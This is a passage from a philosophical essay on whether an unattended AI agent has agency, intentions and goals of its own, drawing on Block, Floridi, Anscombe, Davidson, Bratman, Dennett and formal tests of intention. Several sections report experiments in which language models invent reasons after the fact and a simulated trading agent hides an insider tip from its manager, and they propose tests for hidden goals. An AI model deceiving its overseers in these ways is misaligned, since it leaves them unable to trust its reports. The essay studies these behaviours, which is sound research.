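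An observer could therefore score the museum agent by how accurate its pages are or by how many people visit them. The two scores might differ widely even though the agent is the same. A good score shows that a system's behaviour serves a goal, but it does not by itself show that the system has that goal.

A high score would still be informative, because no system could do well in many unfamiliar environments unless its actions depended on the rewards it had received. This dependence is close to the adaptation that Kenton and colleagues look for in an agent. Skill at a single task, such as Deep Blue's skill at chess, is much weaker evidence of adaptation.

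### Block's lookup table

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block uses "intelligence" to mean having thought or reason. He finds it plausible that this consists in having beliefs, desires and similar states that change in response to one another and to perception. Anything intelligent in this sense has much of what the standard view requires of an agent. However, Block argues that no pattern of outputs can guarantee that a system is intelligent in this sense.

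Block imagines a machine that converses by text for an hour. Only finitely many conversations are short enough to type in that time, so a large team of programmers could in principle list every one in which the machine's side makes sense. To keep the answers consistent, they might write what his Aunt Bertha would say. When a person types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the next line. After the person's reply, it searches for conversations that begin with all three lines, and so on.

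Block's machine would respond sensibly to anything a person typed, yet he concludes that it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of the pun. Similarly, a visitor who laughs at a joke in a museum's automatic email reply is laughing at a joke the curator wrote.

Block argues that the ordinary concept of intelligence already takes account of how someone produces a performance. His example is Jones, who plays two chess grandmasters at once and seems to be a genius, but is copying each grandmaster's moves into the game against the other. People who learn this stop treating Jones's play as evidence of his intelligence. Block uses the case to answer the objection that people normally judge intelligence by what someone can do, so he has changed the meaning of "intelligent".

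Another objection is that the table would be too large to build. Block supposes that there are 10<sup>15</sup> meaningful sentences of twenty words, and that an hour's conversation contains about 100 sentences. This gives (10<sup>15</sup>)<sup>100</sup> = 10<sup>1500</sup> conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that the machine only needs to be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is.

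Legg and Hutter accept that their measure would count Block's machine, a gigantic lookup table, as highly intelligent if it succeeded in a wide range of environments. They care about how well a machine works, which is reasonable for engineers who want powerful machines, but it means that we cannot tell from their score whether a system thinks.

No real program could store a table of conversations that large, so one that converses sensibly about whatever comes up must be doing something else. A language model calculates its replies from its parameters and can produce sentences that nobody has written before. Block accepts that a machine with general mechanisms for learning and solving problems would have its own intelligence, just as a child's intelligence belongs to the child and not to the parents.

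Intelligent output is therefore good evidence of intelligence, though never proof, when one can rule out copying. It is weaker evidence of agency, because someone might establish that the museum agent applies general methods to new problems and still not know whether it wants those problems solved.

### Floridi's "agency without intelligence"

Agency might not require intelligence. Floridi (2023), in *AI as Agency Without Intelligence*, holds that systems such as ChatGPT are agents even though they do not think, reason or understand. They process the form of a text statistically, whereas people work with its meaning.

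Floridi compares the models to lazy students who assemble a coherent essay from a dozen recommended sources without understanding much. Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction*, which opens a discussion of Floridi's work, uses a dishwasher to explain how a machine can succeed at a task without intelligence. The dishwasher cleans plates as well as a person does, by a very different process, because it works inside a closed box built to suit it. Floridi therefore thinks "artificial agency" would be a better name than "artificial intelligence".

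Floridi can call these systems agents because the criteria he developed with Sanders do not mention understanding. Training with rewards improved ChatGPT's replies, whereas a sea wave changes its surroundings but cannot learn to change them better. *Artificial Intelligence is Not Intelligent*, Moritz College of Law's announcement of a lecture by Floridi, lists intention among the things that AI lacks. If AI lacks intention, anyone who follows Davidson would deny that AI systems are agents, so Floridi's claim depends on his weaker definition of agency.

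Striano's *Can artificial agents act?* suggests that whether a model is intelligent depends on what one means by intelligence. On Legg and Hutter's definition, a model that solves many kinds of problem has considerable intelligence whether or not it understands anything. Floridi needs a stronger meaning that requires understanding, and his evidence for denying that models reason is mixed. He reports that ChatGPT could not name the only daughter of Laura's mother, but he expected developers to correct such errors, and current models are far more capable. His main argument is that the underlying process is statistical. That does not settle whether models reason, because a description of cells firing in a brain would not mention reasoning either.

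Maud van Lier, in *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency*, raises two objections to Floridi. The first is that language models do not produce meaningful text by themselves. Someone has to write a suitable prompt, judge the result and ask for corrections, and Floridi himself recommends that students practise these skills. In his example, ChatGPT's summary of *The Divine Comedy* exceeds a 50-word limit, and a user has to notice this. Van Lier concludes that the system produces the text together with a user, who certainly thinks.

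Her other objection concerns who performs the act. She borrows the philosopher Sven Nyholm's idea of collaborative agency, in which an automated system works under a person's supervision and authority. If a person and a model together form the agent that writes the text, and the person guides the work by understanding it, that agent has intelligence.

Both objections describe the use of a chatbot well, but Floridi can reply that when an accountant and a calculator produce a tax return together, this does not show that the calculator's part takes intelligence. Van Lier accepts that a model can generate text without understanding it. Her argument therefore shows that the user and the model together have intelligence, but leaves open whether the model contributes any.

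### When nobody prompts or corrects each output

Van Lier limits her objections to the systems of 2023 and asks whether language models could ever settle things without a prompt. Much of the collaboration she describes is missing from an unattended system. Nobody prompts the museum agent for its forgery page or checks the page afterward. The operator thought about the standing instruction when writing it, but not about the painting.

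Other systems involve more collaboration with people. Holloran reviews his program's changes, and the Salesforce system referred some matters to a person. Van Lier's objection still applies in these cases, but only to the decisions that people made or checked.

The operator still supervises the museum agent in the sense of having authority over it, through the standing instruction and the off-switch. A sleeping museum director has the same kind of authority over a night guard. But if the guard hears a noise and decides to investigate, the judgement is the guard's, and the director's intelligence does not explain it. Similarly, the operator's intelligence cannot explain why the museum agent chose to call this painting a forgery.

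The model trained on text that many people wrote, but human authors also learn from other people's writing, and nobody concludes that they cannot write alone. Van Lier's argument was about a user who actively helps produce a particular text, and the forgery page had no such user.

So her objection fails for outputs that nobody prompts or checks. That does not prove Floridi right, because the page could be the work of an agent with no intelligence, an agent with some intelligence, or a process in which nobody acted. Van Lier's account of agency bears on the last possibility. She proposes that an agent is something that things can be "up to". It behaves in stable patterns that depend on its nature, history and surroundings, but it can always depart from them. For example, an animal has to eat, but it can settle when to eat and how to get to its food.

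Van Lier applies this to laboratories in which an AI system generates hypotheses and has robots test them. These laboratories do work without help that only researchers could do before. But people have often fixed in advance how the system arrives at its hypotheses and experiments, so one could also call this a higher level of automation. She does not choose between the two descriptions.

The museum agent is also hard to place. It can finish a wake without sending anything, which looks like the ability not to act that van Lier thinks an agent may need, although its operator provided that option. Its tokens are drawn at random, which makes it hard to predict, but a die is hard to predict too and is not an agent. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil later proposed a threshold for artificial agents in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*. An agent's accessible history, adaptive repertoire and environment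 must always influence its actions and goals, which must in turn influence all three. The museum agent's notes give it an accessible history that its own actions change, but its main goal stays as the operator wrote it.

### A proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Even great skill at a task leaves these questions open. On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof was found with Anthropic's model Claude and is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that it contains 175,187 files and about 17 million lines. Rubinstein ran four checks, one of them with a second, independently written checking program, and all four finished without errors by the next day.

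Nobody had a proof that could have been stored for Claude to look up, so whatever produced this one was unlike Block's machine. The aim, however, came from people. Alpöge had hoped to work on the problem since he was a student, and he led Claude towards combining two ideas that had worked in a simpler setting. Claude then chose a good part of the method. By Alpöge's account, it far outpaced him and proposed the length of a chain of operations central to the argument, a choice that astonished him.

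The proof also shows that a program can take over some of the checking that van Lier assigned to a thinking user. Lean can verify that each step follows, but someone still has to judge whether the formal theorem states the Riemann hypothesis. Rubinstein's verification explains why it does. He ran it with Claude Code, so here too a person worked with a model.

One could say that Alpöge proved the theorem with a powerful tool, that he and Claude proved it together, or that Claude acted to achieve an aim he had set. The Lean files are the same in each case, and they would be just as correct if a lookup table had somehow produced them.

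*Incited and Inclined but Not Impelled*, a philosophical paper on creativity, classifies AI's mathematical results as productivity, the ability to build new structures from given elements and rules. Its example is an OpenAI model's disproof of a conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points. Creativity, as the paper defines it, also requires responses that suit a situation but are not determined by any identifiable stimulus. According to the paper, people can respond this way, while language models, including those in agent loops, only respond to stimuli.

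The distinction rightly separates skill from the source of an action, but it is hard to apply to an agent that runs for a long time. The museum agent does different things in response to the same instruction because its actions also depend on its notes, its inbox and random draws. An engineer could record all of these and reproduce the output, which nobody can do for a human conversation. This difference may show that people are free of such causes, or only that their causes are harder to record.

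For the Riemann proof, the working record would be more useful than the finished files because it could show who proposed each approach and what Claude did when one failed. If Claude replaced methods that stopped serving the aim with ones that served it, that would be evidence of goal-directed behaviour that the proof's correctness cannot provide.

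## Intention: whether a running system means to do what it does

An intention is the state of aiming at something or being committed to doing it, and it explains why someone acts. On Davidson's view of agency, the museum agent acts only if it has intentions. "Intention" is easy to confuse with "intentionality", the philosophical term for being about something. A belief that it is raining has intentionality because it is about the weather, but it is not an intention.

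The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) distinguishes three forms of intention. A curator may intend to correct a page tomorrow, which is an intention for the future. She may telephone a donor with the intention of apologising. She may delete a page intentionally rather than by accident. Anscombe denied that the word has a different meaning in each case, and philosophers have since disagreed about what the three have in common.

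Their accounts are easier to test on a system that keeps a plan. Suppose that on Monday the museum agent writes in its memory file that it will rebuild the pages on donated works by Friday. It lists three steps: check each record against the catalogue, rewrite the pages, and email the donors. The system wakes every half hour. Each time, the harness copies the plan into the prompt, and the model carries out a step or two and ticks them off. By Thursday the system has woken about 150 times, and no person has read the plan.

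### Anscombe: the question "Why?"

For Anscombe, an action is intentional if the question "Why?" applies to it in the sense that asks for the person's reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* retells her example of a man moving his arm up and down to operate a pump. He is sending poisoned water to a house because he wants to kill the people inside to bring about world peace. Each answer to "Why?" gives a description under which he acts intentionally, and the answers run from means to end. If he had replied that he was not aware he was pumping water, he would not have been pumping it intentionally.

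The same act can therefore be intentional under one description and not under another. If the museum agent publishes a page that insults a donor, it might publish the page intentionally without intentionally insulting the donor.

The museum agent can produce a chain of this kind. When someone asks why it is comparing two records, it can answer that it is preparing to rewrite a page, and that it is doing this to finish the donors' section. But a language model can also compose a good reason after the fact. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, showed this by asking Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6 to secretly choose one of ten numbered options and reply only "DONE". The text up to that point was the same in every run, so each model was in the same state each time and could not yet have made a choice that differed between runs. When he later asked which option it had chosen,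 the answers were spread across all ten.

The models could keep a secret choice if one existed. When Shkolnikov wrote a choice into the text beforehand, they assigned it about 99.9% of the answer probability. If he had supplied a reason along with the choice, the models later gave that reason. Otherwise, they explained whichever option they had happened to name.

The museum agent's explanation is therefore better evidence if it matches a plan written before the act. But Anscombe held that people know what they are doing without observing it. Someone writing on a board can know what she is writing without looking, while her audience has to look. A system that reads its purpose from a file seems more like the audience, although a forgetful person who checks a diary may still be acting intentionally.

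Another example from Anscombe's *Intention* gives a more useful test. A shopper fills his basket from a list while a detective follows him and lists what he puts in it. If either list doesn't match the basket, the shopper changes the basket's contents, while the detective corrects his list. The museum agent uses its plan as the shopper uses his list if it finds an unfinished page and finishes it. If it edits the plan to match whatever it has done, the plan is only a record. An engineer could compare earlier versions of the plan with the website to see which usually happens.

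### Davidson: the right cause in the right way

Davidson held that a reason explains an action only if it causes that action. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Larry goes to a barber who also sells soda. He wants a haircut and would like a soda, and either desire would make sense of the trip. If only the desire for a haircut made him go, then only that desire was his reason for going.

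A desire can cause an act without making it intentional, as the case of the curator whose nervous hand hit the delete key shows. Davidson imagines a man who shoots at someone and misses, but the shot stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the victim to death. He wanted his victim dead, and that desire led to the death, but he did not intentionally kill him in this way. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain. One proposed remedy requires the result to follow the person's plan. Another, for cases like the curator's, requires the desire to guide the movement throughout, so that the movement would have changed if the circumstances had.

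Deviant causal chains could also occur in a language model. Suppose the museum agent's plan includes the entry "rule out forgery". The harness copies this entry into every prompt, and the repeated word makes "forgery" a likelier continuation when the model writes about a painting. The plan would have helped to cause the false page without giving any reason to publish it. An engineer could check for this by varying the catalogue. If the agent calls the painting a forgery whatever the catalogue contains, its aim of accuracy is not guiding what it writes.

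An engineer can therefore test the guidance condition, and a well-built system will often meet it. But Davidson also requires beliefs and desires, which the written plan alone does not supply. He later accepted that people can intend to do things they have not started, such as reviewing a book they have yet to open, and he came to treat an intention as an unconditional judgement that an action is desirable. The sentence "Rebuild the donors' section by Friday" could express such a judgement, but a model could also produce the sentence without making that judgement.

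### Bratman: intentions as plans

Michael Bratman thought Davidson had neglected what intentions do between being formed and being acted on. He describes an intention as an attitude that controls conduct, that people tend to keep without reconsidering, and that they use in working out what to do next. Someone may find holidays in Poughkeepsie and Daytona Beach equally attractive, but once she intends to go to Daytona Beach, the matter is settled. She then has to work out further questions, such as how long to stay and where, and her intention rules out Poughkeepsie if she can take only one holiday.

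Bratman argues that people benefit from plans because they have limited time to deliberate. For these plans to work, a person's intentions must be consistent with one another and with her beliefs. She must also intend the steps she believes are necessary to achieve her ends, and her plans must be fairly stable.

Each of these can be checked in the museum agent's records:

- The plan should set problems. If the catalogue is offline on Tuesday, the museum agent should look for another way to check the records.
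- It should rule out rivals. If a colleague asks for a redesign that would take all week, the museum agent should postpone it or say that the two tasks conflict.
- It should guide conduct. The museum agent should go back to the plan after dealing with emails that have nothing to do with it.
- It should resist trivial reasons for change but give way to good ones, such as news that the museum is returning the paintings.

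A system that did all this would fit Bratman's account better than either of the others. It would also have a similar need for plans, because the record of its work outgrows what its model can process at once.

One objection is that the harness is responsible for the stability, because it pastes the same words into every prompt. The file's survival alone should therefore not count as commitment, since a wall calendar also keeps its entries without intending anything. But copying a plan does not make a model find another way to check the records or turn down a conflicting request. If the museum agent does these things, it is using the plan in its reasoning, and it matters little that the plan is in a file.

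Bratman's account also has a gap, because people do many things intentionally without planning them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of waving to someone and asks why such acts should involve a plan-like state at all. The system might likewise have produced the forgery page in a single wake, without it ever being part of the written plan. The plan would then be good evidence about the week's work but almost no evidence about that page.

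### The intentional stance

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) describes the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance as an observer's strategy of treating a system as if it had beliefs, desires and goals. Dennett counts something as an intentional system if this strategy is the best way to predict and explain what it does.

The stance adds nothing for a wind-up toy, because anyone who knows about the spring can predict its steps. It works for a thermostat, which behaves as if it wanted the room at 20°C, but a description of the switch works equally well. It does not help with the drawing program, because nobody can predict the next picture from knowing that the program "wants" to draw. It is useful for the museum agent, because nobody could work through all of its model's calculations by hand, but someone who treats the agent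 as intending to finish the donors' section can predict that it will email the donors on Friday.

Ward (2025), in *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood*, adopts the intentional stance because it lets people describe AI systems precisely without first settling whether they really have mental states. He treats the stance being useful for describing a system as essentially equivalent to the system adapting robustly across many environments to achieve coherent goals. Language models meet this condition only in part, because irrelevant features of a prompt can change what they do.

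Critics worry that people adopt the intentional stance far too easily. Freire and colleagues cite an experiment by Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel, in which people who watched an animation of simple shapes described pursuit, conflict and escape. Under Dennett's test, however, calling a triangle angry is justified only if that description predicts its next movement better than a rival description does. Applied strictly, the test would rule out many of the intentions that people spontaneously see.

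The stance is less helpful for separating what a system aims at from what it merely brings about. An observer might predict both that the museum agent will publish a page and that the page will upset a donor. To tell which outcome the agent intended, the observer needs to know which one affected what it did.

### Guaranteeing the outcome

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) proposes a test for intention. An agent intends an outcome of its action if some other action would become just as good for the agent once that other action was guaranteed to cause the same outcome. In the paper's example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car as well. He intended to get the money, because he would have had no reason to start the fire if he were going to get it anyway. He did not intend to destroy the car, even though he knew he would,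 because he would still have started the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway.

The formal definition compares two policies, which are rules for choosing what to do in each situation. An agent that follows policy π intends the outcomes *Y* in the circumstances *W* if there is an alternative policy π′ for which

*E*<sub>π</sub>[*U*] ≤ *E*<sub>π′</sub>[*U*<sub>*Y*,*W*</sub>]

*U* is the agent's utility, a number for how good the result is by the agent's own standard, and *E* is the expected value. On the right-hand side, the agent follows π′, but in the circumstances *W*, the outcomes *Y* are fixed at the values they would have had under π. *Y* and *W* must also be as small as possible. Otherwise, a side effect could count as intended just because someone had added it to *Y*.

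Ward and colleagues apply the definition to a program that recommends videos. Half of its users like comedy and half like drama. Each user watches a video that matches this taste, but will also watch anything addictive. The program's utility is 1 if the user watches and 0 otherwise, so showing everyone addictive videos has an expected utility of 1. The alternative might be to show everyone comedy:

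- Without any guarantee, the alternative has an expected utility of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5, which is worse.
- If drama lovers are guaranteed to watch whatever they see, it has an expected utility of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1, which is just as good.

By this comparison, the program showed addictive videos in order to make drama lovers watch. Comparing it with a policy of showing everyone drama gives the same result for comedy lovers. Suppose some users fall asleep with the app running, which the program counts as watching. They would have "watched" under any policy, so the program did not intend that outcome, even though it benefited from it.

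The calculation uses the agent's own beliefs about the world, which matters in another of their cases. Louis is driving to kill his uncle and is so nervous that he runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. Louis did not know who the pedestrian was, so on this definition he did not intend the death he caused. The definition therefore gives the right answer for at least one deviant causal chain.

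#### Testing it on behaviour

An outside observer rarely knows an AI system's utility or its picture of the world. Ward and colleagues therefore give a behavioural version of their definition, which tests whether the system changes what it does when the outcome is fixed. They prove that the two versions agree if the system always responds optimally to such interventions and departs from its usual policy only when doing so strictly increases its utility.

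Researchers tried the behavioural test on GPT-4, an earlier OpenAI model. When a user described a possible heart attack and asked about chewing aspirin, the model told the user to call for emergency help and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was already coming, the model recommended the aspirin. By the test, the first reply was intended to get the user to seek help, because the model changed its reply once help was on the way. In another trial, the researchers told the model to make a user say "banana". The model stopped hinting when the user had already said the word, but carried on when the user said "apple" instead.

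A third trial shows how the test can mislead. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken at face value, this result implies that the model had intended to teach the user to make explosives. More likely, it refused because the extra sentence named the explosive, which either revealed what the text was about or made the model give more weight to avoiding harm. A good test must guarantee the outcome without changing anything else the system responds to, which is difficult when the only way to guarantee the outcome is to mention it.

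The test separates the museum agent from the other three devices quite well. A thermostat would still switch on the heating even if a second heater were certain to warm the room within ten minutes, because it responds only to the present temperature. The toy and the drawing program would also carry on. If the museum agent learned that a colleague would correct a page that afternoon, it would probably leave the page alone, which is evidence that it intended to get the page corrected.

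The same test applies to the forgery page. An engineer could restore the museum agent's files from that night and arrange for the donor to be offended whatever the agent did. If the agent still published the page, it was not trying to offend the donor. The engineer could then give visitors accurate information about the painting from another source. If the agent now did not write the page, its purpose was to inform people, and its mistake was about the painting.

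### Measuring how hard a system tries

Cano Córdoba (2025) measures intention by degree in *Towards Responsible AI*, because real systems are rarely optimal. The method, which he and his colleagues first published in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty* (2023), compares three probabilities of reaching an outcome from a given situation: *P*<sub>max</sub> under the best policy for reaching it, *P*<sub>min</sub> under the best policy for avoiding it, and *P*<sub>agent</sub> under the system's actual policy.

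agency = *P*<sub>max</sub> − *P*<sub>min</sub>

intention quotient = (*P*<sub>agent</sub> − *P*<sub>min</sub>) / (*P*<sub>max</sub> − *P*<sub>min</sub>)

"Agency" here means only how much difference the system could make. If the probabilities were 0.6, 0.2 and 0.5, the agency would be 0.4 and the quotient 0.3/0.4 = 0.75. A high quotient suggests that the system was trying to reach the outcome, but it is weak evidence if the agency is low. Cano Córdoba therefore gives more weight to situations with higher agency when averaging quotients across them.

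His example is a simulated car that hits a pedestrian on a crossing. A parked truck blocked the car's view, and a puddle made the road slippery. He requires an agency of at least 0.5 before drawing any conclusion, then treats a quotient of 0.75 or more as evidence of intention and one of 0.25 or less as evidence against it. In the original sequence, the quotient was 0.73 but the agency was only 0.18, because almost any driver on that road might have hit the pedestrian.

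The method then generates similar sequences, changing how slippery the road is, how cautious the pedestrian is and whether the truck is there. With 20 of these added to the original, the quotient averaged 0.84 and the agency reached 0.50, which is evidence that the car meant to hit the pedestrian. This is correct, because Cano Córdoba had programmed the car to hit the pedestrian if it got the chance. A cautious car scored 0.14. A reckless car that ignored the pedestrian was still at 0.53 after 100 sequences, so the result was inconclusive.

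Cano Córdoba also defines commitment in a way that suits long-running systems. A system is committed to a goal if, from some point on, its quotient stays high whenever the goal is neither almost impossible nor almost certain. The system can give up on a hopeless goal or move on from a finished one and still count as committed. In the museum agent's week, this definition would distinguish steady work on the donors' section from work that happened to finish it.

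The method has two weaknesses as a test of intention. First, it does not account for what the system believes, so a car that misreads 30 km/h signs as 80 km/h would appear to be speeding on purpose, as Cano Córdoba acknowledges. Second, it cannot separate a goal from a side effect that always comes with it. If the fire was the surest way both to get the insurance money and to destroy Alice's car, Bob's quotient would be high for both. The guarantee test handles that case better, while the quotient is more practical for systems that act imperfectly in an uncertain world. Calculating the quotient requires an accurate model of the relevant surroundings, which is possible for a simulated street but much harder for a museum's inbox.

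### Intrinsic and derived intentionality

John Searle would object to these tests because a system can pass them without any of its states being about anything. In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, Keshet (2026) draws on Searle to distinguish intrinsic from derived intentionality. When someone sees a dog in a yard and thinks "there is a dog in the yard", the thought has intrinsic intentionality because it is about the dog and means something to the person thinking it. A thermometer reading of 22°C has only derived intentionality because it is about the temperature only for the people who designed or use the device. The person is mistaken if there is no dog, whereas a thermometer that reads 22°C when the temperature is 15°C is faulty but has not made a mistake.

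Searle argued that manipulating symbols according to formal rules is not enough for understanding. Keshet applies this argument to language models because they learn statistical patterns in text. He thinks adding images or sound has changed little so far, since such models still rely mostly on text. If he is right, the museum agent has no intentions of its own, because its plan is about the donors' pages only for people who read it. Keshet also argues that such systems cannot make commitments and so cannot be morally responsible.

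The thermometer is an easier case than the museum agent. Suppose that on Tuesday the museum agent writes itself a note to ask Mrs Hale about a picture frame, and on Wednesday it emails her. Nobody else has read the note, so no one else's interpretation explains why the agent emailed her. Searle's defenders can answer that the note's words got their meaning from English speakers. The same is true of the words on a person's shopping list, yet the shopper still has thoughts about bread. The derived meaning of the written words therefore doesn't settle whether the states that produced them are about anything.

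An engineer could show that the content of the note matters by changing the name and seeing whether someone else gets the email. A follower of Searle could accept the result and still deny that the note means anything to the museum agent. The two would then agree about everything the system does, so no test of its behaviour could settle their remaining disagreement. People can predict or control the system without settling it, but they can't know whether the system literally intends anything unless they do, or unless they accept Dennett's view that there is no further fact to find.

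### The identifiability problem

Even if a system passes every behavioural test, its goal may not be its own. Shkolnikov calls this an identifiability problem, meaning that two different explanations predict the same observations. His argument runs as follows:

1. A model's response depends on its training and its input. Random sampling affects which response appears, but does not supply a goal.
2. If the prompt supplies a goal, the prompt and the training are enough to explain behaviour that serves it.
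3. The behaviour therefore gives no reason to think that the model has a further goal of its own.

His experiments show how much one can learn before reaching this limit. In one, a model plays a trading program that has bought shares after receiving a secret tip about a merger. Its manager then asks whether it had inside information. Gemma's preference for hiding the tip was 33 percentage points higher when the manager did not already know about it than when she did, and Qwen's was 13 points higher. This resembles the guarantee test, because a denial cannot mislead someone who knows the truth. It is evidence that the models preferred the denial partly because it would mislead her. But the size of the effect depended heavily on wording, falling to 8 points in Gemma and 1 point in Qwen when the questions were phrased negatively.

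The experiments could not show where the aim of misleading her came from. When Shkolnikov gave the models a motive for concealing the tip and also told them how to do it, they concealed it much more than when he gave them only the motive, by about 48 points in Gemma and 24 in Qwen. The instructions therefore had an effect beyond that of the motive, but any strategy that the prompt did not contain could still have come from training.

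In an unattended system, goals can also come from the harness, which may repeat the objective, check the work and send the model back to try again. Shkolnikov suggests testing for this by removing those parts of the harness. If the system then stops working towards the goal, its persistence came from the harness. If it keeps going, that would prove little, since a model with no goal also keeps generating text until it produces a token that marks the end.

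### An experiment that could tell them apart

A stronger experiment would vary the goal the agent is given and check whether it pursues some other goal throughout. Suppose someone suspects that the museum agent, which is instructed to be accurate, is really trying to attract visitors. The experimenter could run many copies of it, instructing some to be accurate, some to be brief and some to reduce visitor numbers, and giving others no goal. Each copy would start with an empty memory file so that it couldn't pick up a goal from earlier notes. It would then have to choose between a sober page and a sensational one that would attract more visitors but serve its instruction slightly less well.

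If the choices follow the instructions, the prompt explains them. If the copies favour the sensational page under every instruction, they may be pursuing visitors, or they may just have learned a sensational style. The guarantee test can separate these two explanations by making the site equally busy whichever page goes up. The preference should then disappear if the copies were pursuing visitors, but remain if it was a habit of style. For further evidence, the experimenter could block one way of attracting visitors and see whether the copies find another.

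The experimenter should also measure the probability that the model gives each choice before it samples a token, as Shkolnikov did. In another of his experiments, when the sampling rule left the false answer possible, about one in five sampled answers was false, even though the models mostly gave the true one a higher probability. A single sensational page could also be an accident of sampling.

A positive result would show that the model has a goal that did not come from its current instructions. The goal would still have come from training, which Shkolnikov counts as an outside source. By that standard, no experiment on a trained model's behaviour could show that a goal is its own, because everything it does depends on its training and its inputs. Sebo cautioned against holding AI to this kind of stricter standard. An experiment can answer the narrower question of whether a goal persists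 when the prompt, memory and harness change. If it did persist, the operator could no longer explain the museum agent's aims by the standing instruction alone.

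## Initiation: whether a human start makes every output the human's

Somebody switched the museum agent on. Even if experiments showed that it pursues a goal under every instruction, a critic could say that nothing it publishes is its own doing, because none of it would have happened without that person. This argument from the human start has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Origination: an output is a system's own act only if the system originates it.
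2. Tracing: everything an unattended system outputs traces back to a human start.
3. Therefore nothing an unattended system outputs is its own act.

The conclusion that every output is the human's follows only if an output that traces back to a human start cannot also originate with the system. That seems right for a wind-up toy but wrong for a pupil, who is the one writing the essay even if she writes it only because a teacher set it.

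### Three senses of "start"

The philosopher Fred Dretske distinguished triggering causes from structuring causes. Ludwig (1993), in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, illustrates the distinction with the thermostat in his house, which turns on the heater when the temperature falls below 68 degrees Fahrenheit. The fall in temperature is the triggering cause, but it does not explain why the thermostat turns on the heater rather than the washing machine. The structuring cause, which is what somebody did when connecting the device, explains that. Dretske's own example, in *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior*, is a computer cursor. Moving the mouse triggers the cursor's movement, and the hardware and programming are the structuring causes.

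The "start" of an output can mean its trigger, the standing set-up that gives the trigger its effect, or the source of the goal that the output serves. The source of the goal differs from the other two. For example, the electrician connected the thermostat, but the householder chose 68 degrees.

| Sense of "start" | Must agents supply it themselves in order to act? | Do people supply it for every output of the museum agent? |
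|---|---|---|
| Trigger | No. Someone who answers a ringing telephone is acting | No. A timer or an email sets off most outputs |
| Standing set-up | No. Nobody builds their own brain | Yes, at the beginning |
| Source of the goal | Perhaps | Largely. The operator wrote the main goal, and the agent works out steps towards it |

The tracing premise is most clearly true when "start" means the set-up, but the origination premise is plausible only when "start" means the goal. The argument looks sound partly because the word changes meaning between the two premises.

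A critic can repair the argument by framing it in terms of goals. On this version, the goal of an up-to-date website belongs to the operator, so the museum agent does not act. But an accountant who files a tax return because her employer told her to is also serving someone else's goal, and she certainly acts. The critic can answer that she took the job for reasons of her own, such as wanting the salary, and that nobody has found any such reason in the museum agent. This difference is real, but it raises the question of where the accountant's own reasons came from.

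### Ringing a bell and paying Jimmy

Dretske (1992), in *The Metaphysics Of Freedom*, asks why causing someone to do something differs from doing it oneself. He offers Jimmy a dollar to wiggle his ears, and Jimmy wiggles them because he wants the dollar. Dretske does not wiggle Jimmy's ears by making the offer, although he would ring a bell by pushing a button connected to it. The offer caused Jimmy to believe he could earn a dollar, and this belief helped cause the wiggling. If whatever causes a cause also causes its effect, the offer caused the wiggling too. The chain eventually leads back to causes over which Jimmy had no control, so his act seems to differ from the bell's ringing only in the kind of switch involved.

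Legal theorists have long treated the two cases differently. H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré held that we do not trace the cause of a later event back through a fully voluntary act. Joel Feinberg applied this to murder, arguing that if one man talks another into killing somebody, the second man is the killer. The first may still be responsible for the death, but that is a separate question from who did the killing.

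Dretske's solution is to identify Jimmy's behaviour with the whole process in which an inner state moves his ears. He thinks a person can cause the inner state without causing this process. Hugh McCann objects in *Dretske on the metaphysics of freedom* (1993) that whatever triggers the first element of a causal sequence causes the sequence. McCann seems right about causation, since someone who pushes over the first domino causes the whole row to fall. So the operator's start is a cause of everything the museum agent publishes. But it does not follow that the operator published it, just as Dretske did not wiggle Jimmy's ears even if he caused them to move.

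Hart and Honoré's principle cannot prove that the museum agent acts, because it applies only where there is a voluntary act. Dretske points out that he could make Jimmy's ears wiggle by setting off a reflex, just as a sudden movement towards someone's face makes them blink. Unlike in the reflex, Jimmy ordinarily wiggles his ears for a reason and would stop if the reason went away. Whether the museum agent resembles Jimmy or the bell therefore depends on the tests for intention, since somebody switched it on in either case.

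### The regress

If agents had to originate everything behind their acts, no person would ever act. A patient woman owes some of her patience to her genes and upbringing. If she worked at becoming patient, her wish to do so also had causes, in a chain that goes back to before she was born.

List (2024) observes in *Can AI systems have free will?* that a judge may ask whether a defendant was sleepwalking, but never whether the defendant controlled the entire process that formed their character. If courts required that kind of control, they could not hold anyone responsible for anything.

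Ludwig's example supports the same point about reasons. If you became convinced that someone had existed for exactly five minutes, you could still explain what he did by his reasons, for instance that he opened a window because he wanted fresh air. Ludwig uses the example against Dretske's theory that reasons explain behaviour through a person's history of learning. It counts equally against the idea that an act belongs to someone only if the act's history also belongs to them.

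Another way to stop the regress is to find a point inside the system where the act begins. Ohmura, Carr and Kuniyoshi (2026), in *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency*, trace a movement back from the muscles to the motor neurons and then to the motor cortex, and ask how far back to go. They see no natural stopping point if all the causes are at one level. They therefore propose that an agent also has a higher level, at which states such as beliefs and desires change according to their own laws. The act begins when a change at this level sets a new target, and feedback then moves the body until it reaches that target.

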